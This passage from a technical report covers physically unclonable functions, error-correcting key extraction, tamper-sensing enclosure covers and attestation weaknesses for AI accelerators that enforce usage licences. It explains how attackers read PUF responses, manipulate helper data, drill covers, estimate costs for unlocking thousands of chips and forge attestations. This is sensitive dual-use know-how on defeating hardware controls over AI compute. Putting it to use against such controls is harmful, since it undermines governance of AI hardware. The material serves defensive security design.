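Here v is the cell's mismatch, σ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cell with a mismatch of 3σ gives the wrong value about once in 740 power-ups, while a cell with a mismatch of 0.5σ is wrong about 31% of the time. An average error rate of 5% therefore comes mostly from a minority of unreliable cells.

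The mismatch has to be random as well as large. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues note in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that many cell layouts place the two inverters' transistors in opposite directions, which can affect their behaviour. If this favours one side, cells on every chip tend towards the same value and become easier to guess.

SRAM PUFs are popular because almost every digital chip already contains suitable memory, but the cells settle into new values only after losing power completely. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary reset of a microcontroller usually leaves its memory powered, so the old contents remain and the chip cannot rebuild its key. A brief voltage dip can have the same effect. An accelerator with an SRAM PUF would need either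 a way to switch off those cells separately or a full power cycle whenever it needed the root key again.

### Temperature and ageing

Zeinzinger and colleagues measured two closely related microcontrollers, with 14 boards of each type. They took a reference reading for each board at 25°C by averaging 50 start-ups, then compared it with individual readings at three temperatures. The average share of wrong bits was:

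| Temperature at start-up | STM32F401RE | STM32F446RE |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 5.29% | 6.79% |
| 25°C | 3.87% | 4.24% |
| 50°C | 5.35% | 7.72% |

The worst reading, from an F446RE at 50°C, had 11.4% of its bits wrong. The two models come from the same product family and 90-nanometre process, so a designer cannot assume one chip's results apply to a similar one. An accelerator on a much newer process would need its own tests.

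The errors depend on the difference between the temperatures at the reference reading and at start-up. A data-centre accelerator might start at room temperature after maintenance, but at well over 50°C if it restarts during a training run. Its error correction has to work in both cases, and the microcontroller tests do not cover the hotter one.

Zeinzinger and colleagues also tested what happens when the error correction is too weak by trying to rebuild 128-bit readings. Reconstruction worked at 25°C but failed at 10°C and 50°C when the correction tolerated five wrong bits, and it worked at all three temperatures when the tolerance was raised to eight. Their unusual correction method needed 1,600 kilobytes of stored data for this, and they recommend conventional codes, which need far less.

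Ageing adds errors gradually, as uneven wear shifts some cells away from the reference the factory recorded. Chips can slow this by overwriting the start-up pattern soon after reading it, which also prevents software from finding it later. An accelerator could also cut power to the PUF cells once it has started. In *The Reliability of SRAM PUF*, Intrinsic ID claims that keys stay reliable for a chip's entire lifetime, even under extreme conditions. The company sells the technology, so a buyer planning to run accelerators hot for years would want test results for the chip's specific manufacturing process.

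### From noisy reading to key

A single wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless, so the chip stores helper data that lets it correct a noisy reading without storing the correct one. A fuzzy extractor is a procedure that uses public helper data to turn a noisy reading into a stable, nearly uniform key.

The usual method, code-offset, uses an error-correcting code. Such a code allows only certain strings, called codewords, which differ from one another in many positions. If noise changes a few bits of a codeword, a decoder can recover the original because it is still the closest codeword.

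The factory enrols each chip once:

1. The chip measures its cells several times and takes the most common value of each. This gives the reference reading R.
2. It draws a random seed and encodes it as a codeword C.
3. It computes the helper data W = R ⊕ C and stores W in ordinary memory.
4. It derives its keys from the seed. If one of these is for signing, it sends the public half to the manufacturer, which certifies it.
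5. It erases R, C, the seed and the keys, and permanently closes the interface used for enrolment.

At every later power-up, the chip repeats the measurement:

1. It reads the cells before anything else can write to them. This gives R′, which differs from R by a few errors e.
2. It computes R′ ⊕ W. Since R′ = R ⊕ e, the result is C ⊕ e, the original codeword with the same few errors.
3. The decoder removes the errors and recovers C, and with it the seed.
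4. A key derivation function turns the seed into the keys that the chip needs.
5. The chip overwrites the reading, the codeword and the seed. It erases each key after use.

For example, suppose the code has only two codewords, 0000000 and 1111111. A group of seven cells reads 1011001 at enrolment, and the randomly chosen codeword is 1111111. The helper data is the XOR of the reading and the codeword, 0100110. If one cell later flips and the group reads 1011101, XORing this with the helper data gives 1111011. Most of these bits are 1, so the decoder recovers 1111111.

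The PUF supplies only the measurement. The key derivation function is an ordinary cryptographic algorithm that would work just as well on a secret from fuses. Vendors often sell measurement, correction and derivation together and call the whole package a PUF, which makes two limits of the derivation function easy to miss. It cannot correct errors, because one wrong input bit produces a completely different key, and it cannot make the secret harder to guess. A 256-bit key derived from one of a million possible seeds has only a million possible values.

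Delvaux and colleagues describe variants of this scheme that hash the corrected reading R instead of the seed. A manufacturer that needs a particular key on the chip, such as a shared key for decrypting firmware, can encrypt it with a key derived from the PUF and store the encrypted key in ordinary memory.

### How many cells a key needs

Suppose each cell has a 5% chance of being wrong and the designer uses seven cells for each bit of a 128-bit key. A majority vote fails if at least four of the seven are wrong:

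P(bit) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95⁷⁻ⁱ, for i = 4 to 7, ≈ 0.019%

The key fails if any of its 128 bits is wrong:

P(key) = 1 − (1 − P(bit))¹²⁸ ≈ 2.5%

In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators that each start once a day, about 2,500 would fail to rebuild their keys every day. A second attempt would usually succeed if the errors were random, but less often if heat or ageing had shifted the cells. At an error rate of 10%, the chance of failure per start would rise to about 30%.

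Delvaux and colleagues warn that a design with an acceptable average failure rate can still produce some unreliable devices, because some chips have noisier cells than others and fail more often. They give one failure in a million key reconstructions as a common target.

More repetition would reduce the failures, but the helper data would reveal more. In the seven-cell example, the helper data is always either the reading itself or the reading with every bit flipped. Anyone who sees it knows which cells agree with one another, so only one bit per group remains secret. In general, when a code packs k secret bits into n cells, the helper data reveals at most n − k bits, which here is 896 − 128 = 768.

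If every cell were a perfect coin toss, 896 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, would go in and 128 would remain. Real cells usually have a slight bias. Suppose an attacker's best guess about any cell is right 54% of the time, which corresponds to about 0.9 bits of entropy per cell. The guaranteed remainder is then:

896 × 0.9 − 768 ≈ 38 bits

A computer that tests a billion keys per second could try 2³⁸ possibilities in about five minutes. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) cites the current recommendation of BSI, Germany's information security agency, which is a minimum of 120 bits.

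The guarantee is pessimistic because it covers the worst possible pattern of bias. If the cells are independent and merely favour one value, the formula that Delvaux and colleagues derived for repetition codes leaves about 101 bits, which is still below the recommendation. The loss comes from groups with uneven helper data. If a group's helper data has six bits of one kind and one of the other, an attacker who guesses that the six corresponding cells hold the favoured value will be right about two times in three.

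A better code solves both problems with little more memory. One code that Delvaux and colleagues compare works on 1,023 cells at once and corrects up to 87 errors. At an error rate of 5%, it fails about once in a million starts. It reveals at most 675 bits, so at 0.9 bits per cell at least 245 bits remain, more than enough for a 128-bit key. However, its decoder is complicated. Many designers simplify it by splitting the cells into smaller sections, but then they need more cells for the same reliability.

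*Secure Sketch Metamorphosis*, by Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, proves that seven helper-data constructions, including code-offset, lose the same amount of entropy when they use the same code and the same cells, so choosing a different kind of helper data does not reduce the leak.

### Dealing with bias

If the cells are predictable enough, an attacker can recover the key from the public helper data without touching the chip. *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs* (Maes, van der Leest and colleagues, 2015) considers how much bias a practical design can withstand. Its example combines a repetition code with a stronger code to produce a 128-bit key from 2,880 cells, or 360 bytes of memory, and fails less than once in a million attempts at error rates up to 15%. The design starts from a 180-bit seed, and the 52 spare bits compensate for the information leaked by the helper data as long as between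 41.8% and 58.2% of the cells start as 1.

Adding more spare bits soon stops helping. If the share of cells that power up as 1 falls outside roughly 40% to 60%, Maes and colleagues recommend removing the bias before the code-offset step, using a method that John von Neumann devised for biased coins. The chip groups its cells in pairs and discards pairs whose values match. The remaining pairs are 01 or 10, which are equally likely however biased the cells are, provided the cells are independent.

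Removing the bias requires extra cells. If 30% of cells start as 1 and the design needs 1,000 unbiased bits, the basic method uses 5,334 cells, while an improved version that keeps both values of each pair uses 2,794. Hashing the biased reading instead would not work, because any error in the reading would scramble the hash before the decoder could correct the error.

With these methods, an attacker may learn more if the same chip is enrolled several times, because noise changes which pairs the chip keeps. Maes and colleagues offer a variant that avoids this but needs a stronger code. A manufacturer that expects to renew keys in the field would need that variant or a way to prevent repeated enrolment.

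### When an attacker changes the helper data

Designers usually assume that an attacker can read the helper data. An owner with the chip on a bench can often rewrite it too, then check whether the chip still starts. Each success or failure reveals a little about the hidden PUF reading, and the owner can restart the chip thousands of times.

The damage an attacker can do by altering helper data depends on the scheme. Some designs store a list of the most reliable cells and use only those. Delvaux and colleagues found these designs highly vulnerable, because an attacker who alters the list can learn which cells hold equal values and eventually nearly the whole reading. Delvaux and Verbauwhede found that an attacker could use manipulation to recover part or all of the key from several published PUFs based on ring oscillators, small circuits whose frequencies vary from chip to chip. In 2015,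 Delvaux and colleagues knew of no general attack on the standard code-offset method, although changing the helper data could reveal which cells were unreliable.

One remedy is to feed the helper data into the key derivation function along with the secret, so that any alteration produces a wrong key and every failure looks the same. The designer can also keep the helper data in write-once memory, which does not need to be secret. An attacker can still damage the helper data and stop the chip from rebuilding its key, but this does not benefit a thief, or an owner whose accelerator refuses to run without the key.

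### Boot designs and products that use PUFs

A PUF can replace the stored root key in a start-up chain like that of Graphcore's prototype. Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, built such a system for small connected devices. A ring-oscillator PUF supplies the root key to code in unchangeable boot memory. That code combines the key with a hash of the next firmware, as Graphcore's controller does. This added less than 1% to start-up time.

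*Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor* (Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas, 2018) describes the PUF-based start-up of a research processor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Software in the processor's boot memory turns the PUF output into a signing key pair. The processor signs the next piece of software with the private key and immediately destroys that key, while the manufacturer certifies the public key. The design also reduces the usual trade-off between error correction and secrecy. It measures how far apart two ring-oscillator frequencies are, so the chip can identify its reliable bits without storing that information where an attacker could read it.

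Lebedev and colleagues' design keeps the private key from the manufacturer, which they assume builds the chip honestly but would like to learn its keys. A PUF alone does not ensure this, because a factory can instead calculate the helper data on its own computers, where it would see the PUF reading. A PUF is also not the only way to keep the key from the manufacturer, since Graphcore's controller generates its own root key too. The PUF's particular advantage is that the chip does not need to store a permanent secret.

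*SecuCode* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2018) moves the demanding error correction from the device to a server, for sensors that run on power harvested from radio waves. The sensor produces new helper data for each reading, and the server corrects errors using its copy of the reference reading. The sensor uses the resulting shared key to authenticate firmware updates, then discards it. An accelerator should not adopt this arrangement, because it has ample computing power to do the correction itself and the manufacturer would have to keep a database of every chip's secret reading.

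Commercial chips have used PUFs for over a decade. Helfmeier and colleagues report that by 2014 NXP had announced an SRAM PUF for its smartcard chips and Microsemi had announced one for its own products. Lebedev and colleagues describe Xilinx programmable chips that use a PUF key to encrypt other keys, which in turn protect the customer's circuit design. Microchip's *SRAM Physically Unclonable Function (SRAM-PUF)* describes devices that derive two master keys. One encrypts the keys that protect the customer's design, and the other protects a secure memory where customers can store their own secrets.

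*Protecting the IoT with Invisible Keys*, a white paper promoting SRAM PUFs, lists data centres among their markets and cites their high-level security certification. The technology is therefore mature enough to sell, but the paper does not show that any leading AI accelerator uses it for its root key.

### Compared with a key in fuses

Both kinds of key can be unique to a device and can feed the same key derivation function. They differ mainly in what an attacker finds at each stage of the chip's life.

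| Situation | Root key in fuses or antifuses | Root key from an SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Chip is off or broken | Bits remain on the die | Only helper data remains |
| Chip is starting | Key passes through circuits | Reading, seed and key pass through circuits |
| Chip is running | Bits remain; working copies may be erased | Secrets are gone if the chip has erased them |
| Temperature changes | Little effect | More errors to correct |
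| Owner wants the key erased for good | Write the remaining blank bits | Destroy the PUF, or every copy of the helper data |

The last row is a disadvantage for zeroization. A chip can overwrite a PUF key instantly, but it will rebuild the same key at the next start because the transistor mismatch is still there. Deleting the helper data prevents this only if nobody has kept a copy, and helper data is public by design. Permanent erasure therefore needs something like the University of Vermont's self-destructing PUF, or a second secret that the key derivation function also requires, stored elsewhere on the chip where an alarm can erase it.

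A PUF also cannot replace the permanent memory that a licensing scheme needs for its licence counter and the provider's public key.

### Is the key really not stored?

Microchip says that its PUF keys "are not stored 'on the chip'" and are present only for a very short time. The white paper on invisible keys claims more broadly that "no secrets reside on the IC". Both descriptions are reasonable for an unpowered chip. Once the chip powers up, however, memory cells hold the PUF reading, registers hold the seed and the keys, and wires carry them between circuits.

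Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin (2013) characterised a proof-of-concept SRAM PUF, then used a focused ion beam to edit the circuit of a second chip so that it gave an identical response. PUFs are supposed to make such copying impossible. In practice, an attacker who has the PUF's response and the public helper data can calculate the key on a computer without making a physical clone.

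Reading the response is therefore the more important result. The group's later review, by Helfmeier and colleagues, includes a laser image, taken through the back of the silicon, of a microcontroller made on a 180-nanometre process. Individual cells are too small to see, but the stored values form a visible pattern from which the researchers recovered the full response. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) concludes that SRAM PUFs only "marginally improve security" over conventional key storage, because standard failure-analysis equipment can recover the response.

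The problem extends beyond PUFs. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues state in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* that all chips with SRAM are in principle unprotected against their laser technique, including programmable chips that keep keys in battery-powered memory. An accelerator's much smaller cells would blur the image the laser produces, but its designers could not rely on this alone, because an attacker can also target the registers the key passes through, or wait for the chip to decrypt the data and take the data instead.

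Quickly erasing the reading makes these attacks harder. If a chip needs its root key for ten milliseconds at each start and starts once a day, the key exists for about one nine-millionth of the time. Malicious software that arrives after the erasure cannot read the key. But an attacker in a laboratory controls when the chip starts and may be able to stop it before the erasure. Helfmeier and colleagues point out that disabling the processor leaves the start-up values readable in memory. The erasure would therefore have to run in hardware that does not depend on the processor and can detect a stopped clock.

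The judgement that PUFs are only marginally better than fuses looks harsh now that IOActive has imaged antifuses on an unpowered chip. An attacker on a PUF has to open the package, keep the chip working, get past any active countermeasures and find the secret during a brief interval, and has to repeat this work for every chip. That is a real improvement over a fuse, but an attacker with enough skill and money can still succeed. The Berlin experiments show that a capable laboratory can do it when the countermeasures are weak.

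Probing a PUF does not necessarily destroy its secret, though vendors sometimes claim it does. Helfmeier and colleagues found that tamper evidence in PUFs is "generally assumed and seldom verified". An attacker can remove as much as 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM PUF, because the mismatch lies in a thin layer of transistors that the grinding does not reach. Manufacturers also design the reading to stay stable despite heat, voltage changes and age, and this stability also preserves it during careful tampering. The researchers propose using a PUF that measures a protective coating instead, so that cutting through the coating would change the key.

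## Enclosures whose own measurements form the key

An enclosure PUF takes its reading from a protective cover, so an intruder who cuts through the cover changes the reading and the device can no longer rebuild its key. An SRAM PUF identifies a chip but does not protect the rest of it. Its reading stays the same if someone opens the package, probes a data bus or replaces a voltage regulator beside the chip, so the chip still rebuilds the correct key at the next start.

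Immler, Obermaier and colleagues draw this distinction in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) to explain why they put the PUF in a cover. A cover can protect processors, memory chips and power regulators that weren't designed to resist attack. It could also protect the wires and registers that carry the key while the chip rebuilds it. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that an attacker can't reach those wires and registers without first destroying the PUF.

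### From a coating on the chip to a cover around the board

Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues (2006) built an early version at Philips Research, described in *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings*. They sprayed chips with a hard, opaque coating containing particles of random size, shape and position. Sensors in each chip's top metal layer measured the capacitance of the coating above them. One of the 31 sensors served as a reference, and the other 30 supplied three bits each, which gave a 90-bit fingerprint. The coating contained about 6.6 bits per sensor, according to a formula in *Information-theoretic analysis of coating PUFs* (Skoric, Maubach and colleagues, 2006), but measurement noise made the finer detail unreliable.

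Repeated readings of the same chip differed in fewer than four bits. The group then used a focused ion beam to make two holes in one coating. Each hole went only a quarter of the way through, yet 14 of the 90 bits changed, because the beam had also implanted ions that altered the surrounding coating.

That is too many errors for the chip to correct, so it would fail to rebuild its key. But an attacker who could read the damaged fingerprint with a probe would already know most of it. For a 128-bit key, Tuyls and colleagues estimated that the attacker would have about 2⁵¹ candidates left. A computer testing a billion keys per second could try them all in about 26 days.

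The coating also covered only the wiring side of the chip. The group left open how to protect the back, which is the more exposed side of an accelerator die. Immler and colleagues add that a manufacturer would need a specially coated version of every chip on the board. Even then, an attacker could reach the board itself to glitch the power supply or measure power consumption.

In 2018, Immler and other colleagues presented a foil that wraps around a circuit board. The foil measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres and is about 0.3 millimetres thick, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022). It has two layers of copper electrodes with plastic between them, and copper shielding on both outer faces to block electric fields. The 2019 design uses covers on the top and bottom of the board instead. The covers use standard flexible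 circuit boards, whereas the foil needed a custom manufacturing process. Immler and colleagues tested 115 covers.

The electrode lines in the foil are 100 micrometres wide and 100 micrometres apart, so a hole 300 micrometres across will cut some of them. Immler and colleagues chose 300 micrometres as the threshold partly because test requirements for payment hardware imply it. They argue that a useful attack would need several such holes, or a single hole 3 to 6 millimetres wide, because working on a chip through one tiny, deep hole is impractical. Garb and colleagues note that lasers can make much narrower holes. They rely on a thick casing and potting material to keep probes from reaching the circuits through such holes.

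### How electrodes become a key

Wherever electrodes from the two layers cross, they form a tiny capacitor. Small manufacturing differences give each capacitor a slightly different value, but the thickness of the copper can shift many values together. The measuring circuit therefore records the difference between the capacitances that a pair of electrodes in one layer forms with a single electrode in the other. With 16 electrodes per layer, 8 pairs × 16 electrodes gives 128 differences, which serve as the cells of the PUF.

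The capacitance differences have a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads), while the measurement noise is about 1.7 femtofarads. The differences are large enough relative to the noise for the circuit to sort each value into more than two levels. With eight levels, each cell supplies three bits.

At power-up, the circuit under the cover goes through five steps:

1. It checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits.
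2. It measures all 128 differences, which takes about 50 milliseconds, and removes offsets shared by whole groups of electrodes.
3. It assigns each difference to a level and uses helper data to correct errors and recover the key.
4. It uses this key to decrypt the device's other keys, which are in ordinary memory in encrypted form. If decryption fails, it raises an alarm and erases the device's secrets.
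5. It begins to monitor the cover continuously.

The last step is necessary because the device now holds working keys in memory, and drilling through the cover does not erase them. While it runs, the device therefore behaves like a conventional tamper-responsive module.

### Why the cover needs no battery

When the device is off, it has no key to erase. An intruder can cut through the cover without setting off an alarm, but the damage changes the measurements the device needs to rebuild the key. Disabling the alarm beforehand does not help the intruder, whereas on a battery-backed module it could let them take the stored key.

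Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically send battery-backed modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs, to avoid false alarms. One Hewlett-Packard module they studied relied on ten batteries. A device with a PUF cover can be stored in a warehouse without power.

Accidental damage to the cover also makes the keys inaccessible. Garb and colleagues' scheme allows for this by choosing the key at random and using helper data to tie it to the cover, so the manufacturer can enrol the device again, for example after transport. On an accelerator with a usage licence, the manufacturer would have to control re-enrolment. Otherwise, the owner could open the enclosure, tamper with the hardware, then fit and enrol a new cover.

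### Tolerating heat without tolerating holes

The cover's capacitance changes with temperature, humidity and age. In the measurements Garb and colleagues analysed, taken from −20 to 60°C, most values shifted by no more than about 9 femtofarads from their 20°C readings, but the largest shift, at 60°C, was about 20 femtofarads. If the designer divides the values into eight equally likely levels, the narrowest are just under 10 femtofarads wide, so shifts of this size can easily move a value into the wrong level.

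Stronger error correction would let the device start despite these shifts, but an ordinary code corrects wrong values whatever their cause. Suppose the code could repair any 25 wrong values out of 128, to cope with a hot day. If a drill destroyed 23 values, the device would still start normally with a hole in its cover. An intruder who had read the surviving values could also use the code to calculate the missing ones.

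Removing shared offsets creates a similar conflict because it makes the readings less sensitive to both temperature and drilling. In Garb and colleagues' data, a drilling attack increased the standard deviation of the readings by about 44 femtofarads before this step but only about 11 after it. The smaller increase was still nearly four times the effect of temperature.

A limited-magnitude code suits an enclosure because it corrects only small shifts, such as a move to the neighbouring level, and leaves large jumps uncorrected. Garb and colleagues advise against choosing only the most reliable cells, a common technique for silicon PUFs, because it creates "blind spots" where damage would not affect the key. A designer can also narrow the supported temperature range. The design by Garb and colleagues supports 5 to 35°C, and they did not analyse humidity or ageing.

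### Secrecy as a gap in knowledge

Garb and colleagues based their error correction on the wiretap model, which Aaron Wyner introduced in 1975. In this model, an eavesdropper listens to a sender's message over a worse connection than the intended receiver has. Wyner showed that the sender can encode the message so that the receiver understands it and the eavesdropper learns almost nothing.

For an enclosure, the message passes from the device at enrolment to the same device at a later start. The device receives its original measurements with some added noise. The eavesdropper is an intruder who reads the measurements through a damaged cover and so misses some of them. The secrecy capacity is the difference between what the owner's device and the attacker learn:

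C = I(device) − I(attacker)

Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that a later reading reveals about the enrolled value of a cell. If the attacker gets the same readings as the device except for a destroyed fraction p, then:

C = I − (1 − p)I = pI

With four levels, a reading reveals about two bits per cell. The secrecy capacity is about 0.36 bits per cell if the intrusion destroys 18% of the cells. It is zero if the attacker can read the cells without destroying any, and then no code can keep the key secret.

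A wiretap code uses this gap by mixing the secret with random data. Garb and colleagues chose a polar code, which turns 128 noisy positions into some that are easy to decode and others that are almost useless. The almost useless positions hold fixed values, and those that even the attacker could decode hold the random data. The secret goes in positions that the device can decode but the attacker mostly cannot. In simulations at 20°C, their best eight-level version failed about once in a million starts. They estimated that an attacker would face about 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

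### How many cells are enough?

Georg Maringer and Matthias Hiller dispute that estimate in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, published in February 2025. In the 2018 foil, a drill wider than 300 micrometres destroys one electrode in each layer, and with them 23 of the 128 values (18%). At three bits each, those values contain 69 bits, so the attacker has at most 2⁶⁹ possibilities to try. A million computers, each testing a billion keys per second, could try them all in about a week. Maringer and Hiller calculate that 100-bit security would need at least 389 cells.

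Maringer and Hiller analyse two kinds of attacker. Both open the cover while the device is off, then switch it on to take readings. The "digital" attacker taps the wire that carries the finished measurements and gets one set of readings before the device detects the damage. The "analogue" attacker connects directly to the electrodes and can measure them repeatedly with perfect precision, but has to make more holes. They assume that these holes destroy 36% of the cells, compared with 18% for the digital attacker.

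The numbers below are for 128-bit security, one failed start in a million, and equally likely levels. The minimum applies to the digital attacker.

| Levels per cell | Minimum number of cells | Enough against digital attacker | Enough against analogue attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,038 | 1,938 | 1,938 |
| 4 | 606 | 1,399 | 1,399 |
| 8 | 459 | 1,508 | 1,511 |
| 16 | 420 | 2,194 | 5,983 |
| 32 | 401 | 2,150 | Over 20,000 |

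With eight levels, a designer therefore needs at least 459 cells, and 1,508 are enough against the digital attacker. Using four levels minimises the number of cells needed to guarantee security against either attacker, to about 1,400. Finer levels extract more information from each cell, but they also help the analogue attacker, who measures perfectly and can tell apart levels that the device mixes up.

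Dividing 128 bits by the capacity of 0.36 bits per cell gives only about 356 cells. But capacity is an average over a very large number of cells, and a real cover has to allow for bad luck. For n cells, the number of secure key bits per cell is at least roughly:

C − √(V₁/n) × Q⁻¹(ε) − √(V₂/n) × Q⁻¹(δ)

ε is the failure rate the designer accepts, and δ, here 2⁻¹²⁸, limits how much the attacker may learn. V₁ and V₂ measure how much the information varies between cells, and Q⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With four levels, nearly all of the penalty comes from the last term. The calculation assumes each cell has an independent 18% chance of being destroyed, so it has to allow for an extremely lucky attacker who destroys far fewer than 18% of the cells.

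Maringer and Hiller acknowledge that this is an approximation. A drill of a given size destroys a fairly predictable number of cells, so the true requirement may be lower than their figures. But a narrower tool could do less damage. If the attack destroyed only 10% of the cells, the number of cells that would be enough with four levels would rise from 1,399 to 2,664.

The model also leaves out several practical problems. It assumes that the device has already compensated for temperature and other environmental changes, so that only random noise remains. It treats the cells as independent and does not cover signals that leak through the cable into the enclosure. The 36% figure for the analogue attacker is assumed, not measured. The model shows that suitable codes exist but does not construct one that a small processor could run.

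A cover with 1,400 cells would need about 53 electrodes per layer instead of 16. If the designer only made the cover larger to fit them, a hole that cut one electrode in each layer would destroy a smaller fraction of the cells, about 6%. The designer would therefore have to make the lines finer, so that the same drill cut several at once. Maringer and Hiller consider finer lines feasible. But lines about a third as wide might require more specialised manufacturing, and Immler and colleagues chose flexible circuit boards partly to avoid depending on specialised suppliers.

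### Fitting a cover around a hot accelerator

Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding a PUF mesh in the wall of an accelerator enclosure. Immler and colleagues designed their cover for devices such as the hardware security modules that banks use, which give off much less heat than accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues, including Immler, still list robust protection for AI hardware against well-resourced attackers as an open challenge.

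The foil contains plastic, which conducts heat too poorly to sit between the die and its cooler, so the foil would have to surround both. Even there, the accelerator could easily heat the cover beyond the 35°C that Garb and colleagues' code supports. It could also heat the cover unevenly, whereas subtracting shared offsets works best when a whole group of electrodes shifts together. The device would have to rebuild its key both after a cold night in a warehouse and immediately after a crash at full load.

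Liquid cooling could keep the cover's temperature steadier, but the pipes need openings many times wider than the 300-micrometre holes that the cover is designed to detect. A sealed coolant loop would avoid these openings, but the designer would have to cover its heat exchanger with sensors without blocking the heat. The accelerator's power and data cables also have to pass through the boundary.

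A failed start can be serious because a wrong key triggers erasure in Garb and colleagues' design. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators that each start once a day, a failure rate of one in a million would cause about 37 false erasures a year. Maringer and Hiller's figures suggest that better reliability need not require a much larger cover. With four levels, 1,400 cells are enough for a failure rate of one in a billion, only one more cell than for one in a million. The fleet would then have about one false erasure every 27 years, if temperature and ageing cause no additional errors.

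Petrie and Aarne warn that generating a key from an enclosure PUF might take seconds, which could be too slow to respond to some attacks. Garb and colleagues' figure of 50 milliseconds covers only the measurements, not the error correction. At the same speed per cell, measuring a cover with 1,400 cells would take a little over half a second, although a circuit that measures several cells at once could be faster.

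A delay at start-up does not expose the key, because the key does not exist until the measurement is complete. But a training run can last for months, and a device that measured its cover only at start-up would not detect a new hole until the next restart. Repeating the measurement every few seconds would still leave time for a fast attack on the working keys. Active sensors therefore have to take over before the device decrypts those keys. They can run on the accelerator's power supply, with a capacitor as backup in case an attacker cuts the power.

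## Whether one successful attack extends to many chips

Getting through an enclosure or reading a key from a die defeats one chip. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so an owner who wants to escape a licence has to repeat the attack on each one, unless the first success yields something that works on all of them.

### Development cost and cost per chip

Developing an attack is a one-time cost. It includes finding the right circuits, ruining practice chips and working out a reliable method. Repeating the attack costs labour and machine time for every chip, and some chips will not survive. The total is:

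total cost = F + (n/y)v + n(1/y − 1)P

F is the development cost, n the number of usable chips the attacker wants, y the share of chips that survive an attempt, v the cost per attempt and P the price of a chip. To get n usable chips, the attacker must make n/y attempts, which ruin n(1/y − 1) chips.

Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 unlocked accelerators at $30,000 each, half of them survive, each attempt costs $5,000 and development costs $5 million:

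- Development: $5 million
- 20,000 attempts: $100 million
- 10,000 ruined accelerators: $300 million

The total is $405 million, or $40,500 per usable chip. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published the cost of such an attack on an accelerator. The $5,000 assumed for each attempt covers roughly a day on a focused ion beam workstation with an operator, at the prices IOActive found.

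The attacker also has to buy the 10,000 chips that survive, which brings total spending to $705 million. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly considers a clandestine project with a budget of about $1 billion to unlock 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could afford the attack in this example.

At this scale, development adds only $500 per chip, so doubling the development cost would do little to deter attackers. The survival rate matters far more. If 90% of the chips survived, the total cost would fall to about $94 million, or $9,400 per chip. Attackers also improve with practice, so the average survival rate over thousands of attempts would probably be higher than early results suggest. A tamper response that permanently disables the chip counters this by keeping the survival rate low.

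Time is another limit. If each attempt occupied a workstation for a day, 20 workstations would need about two years and nine months to make 20,000 attempts. By then, newer accelerators would outperform the unlocked ones.

### When one extraction is enough

If instead every chip checks its licences with the same secret key, and anyone with this key can also create licences, the attacker needs only one successful extraction. With the same inputs, this costs about $5.04 million, or $504 for each of 10,000 chips. Unlocking another 10,000 costs almost nothing, and if the attacker publishes the key, other owners can use it for free.

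Device-unique keys prevent this because the key from one chip does not unlock another. An attacker who has to unlock chips one by one again faces the $405 million cost. But some failures affect many chips even when every chip has its own key.

**The licence provider's signing key leaks.** Anyone who has this key can sign valid licences for every chip that accepts its signatures. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping the key in certified hardware security modules, requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it, and giving each batch of chips a different key. The provider also needs backups, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips, but each backup is another copy that could leak.

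Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that the makers of server processors know each chip's attestation key or the secret used to derive it. A thief who copied a manufacturer's records of these would have the keys of many chips without touching any of them. The Graphcore prototype avoids this risk because its root key never leaves the controller.

**A firmware copy leaks.** If a chip's tamper response relies on wiping common firmware, one leaked copy could help restore every wiped chip.

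**Someone finds a software flaw.** Chips of one model run the same start-up code, so a flaw that exposes the keys to software is likely to work on all of them. The attacker ruins no chips and pays almost nothing per attempt, so the total cost stays close to F however many chips they attack.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the confidential-computing technology in AMD's server processors, describes such a flaw. Each processor derives its attestation key from its own fused secrets. On the generation called Milan, researchers combined a flaw in firmware decryption with missing protection against writing to the fuses to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys, using software alone. They could then forge reports for any firmware version. A patch closed the first flaw in the chain. Because each device's keys are unique, an attacker still had to run the software on each chip, but that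 takes far less effort than opening each one.

### One attestation key for many machines

An attacker has to attack each chip they want to unlock, but may need only one key to make false statements about many machines. This is because a valid signature shows that the signer had a genuine chip's key, but not where that chip is or which machine is doing the work.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik demonstrated this on server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes their device, which observes the traffic between a processor and its memory. They built it from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The team used the resulting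 patterns to recover an attestation key from an Intel machine that had Intel's fully trusted status.

With that key, they could sign reports for any computer, including one with no protection. They needed only one machine and did not have to open or ruin a processor.

The team also defeated attestation checks on NVIDIA GPUs without extracting a GPU's key. They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. Applications accepted it while their workloads ran without protection. Even perfect protection of the GPU's key would not have prevented this, because the checks did not establish that the GPU was in the computer that presented the attestation.

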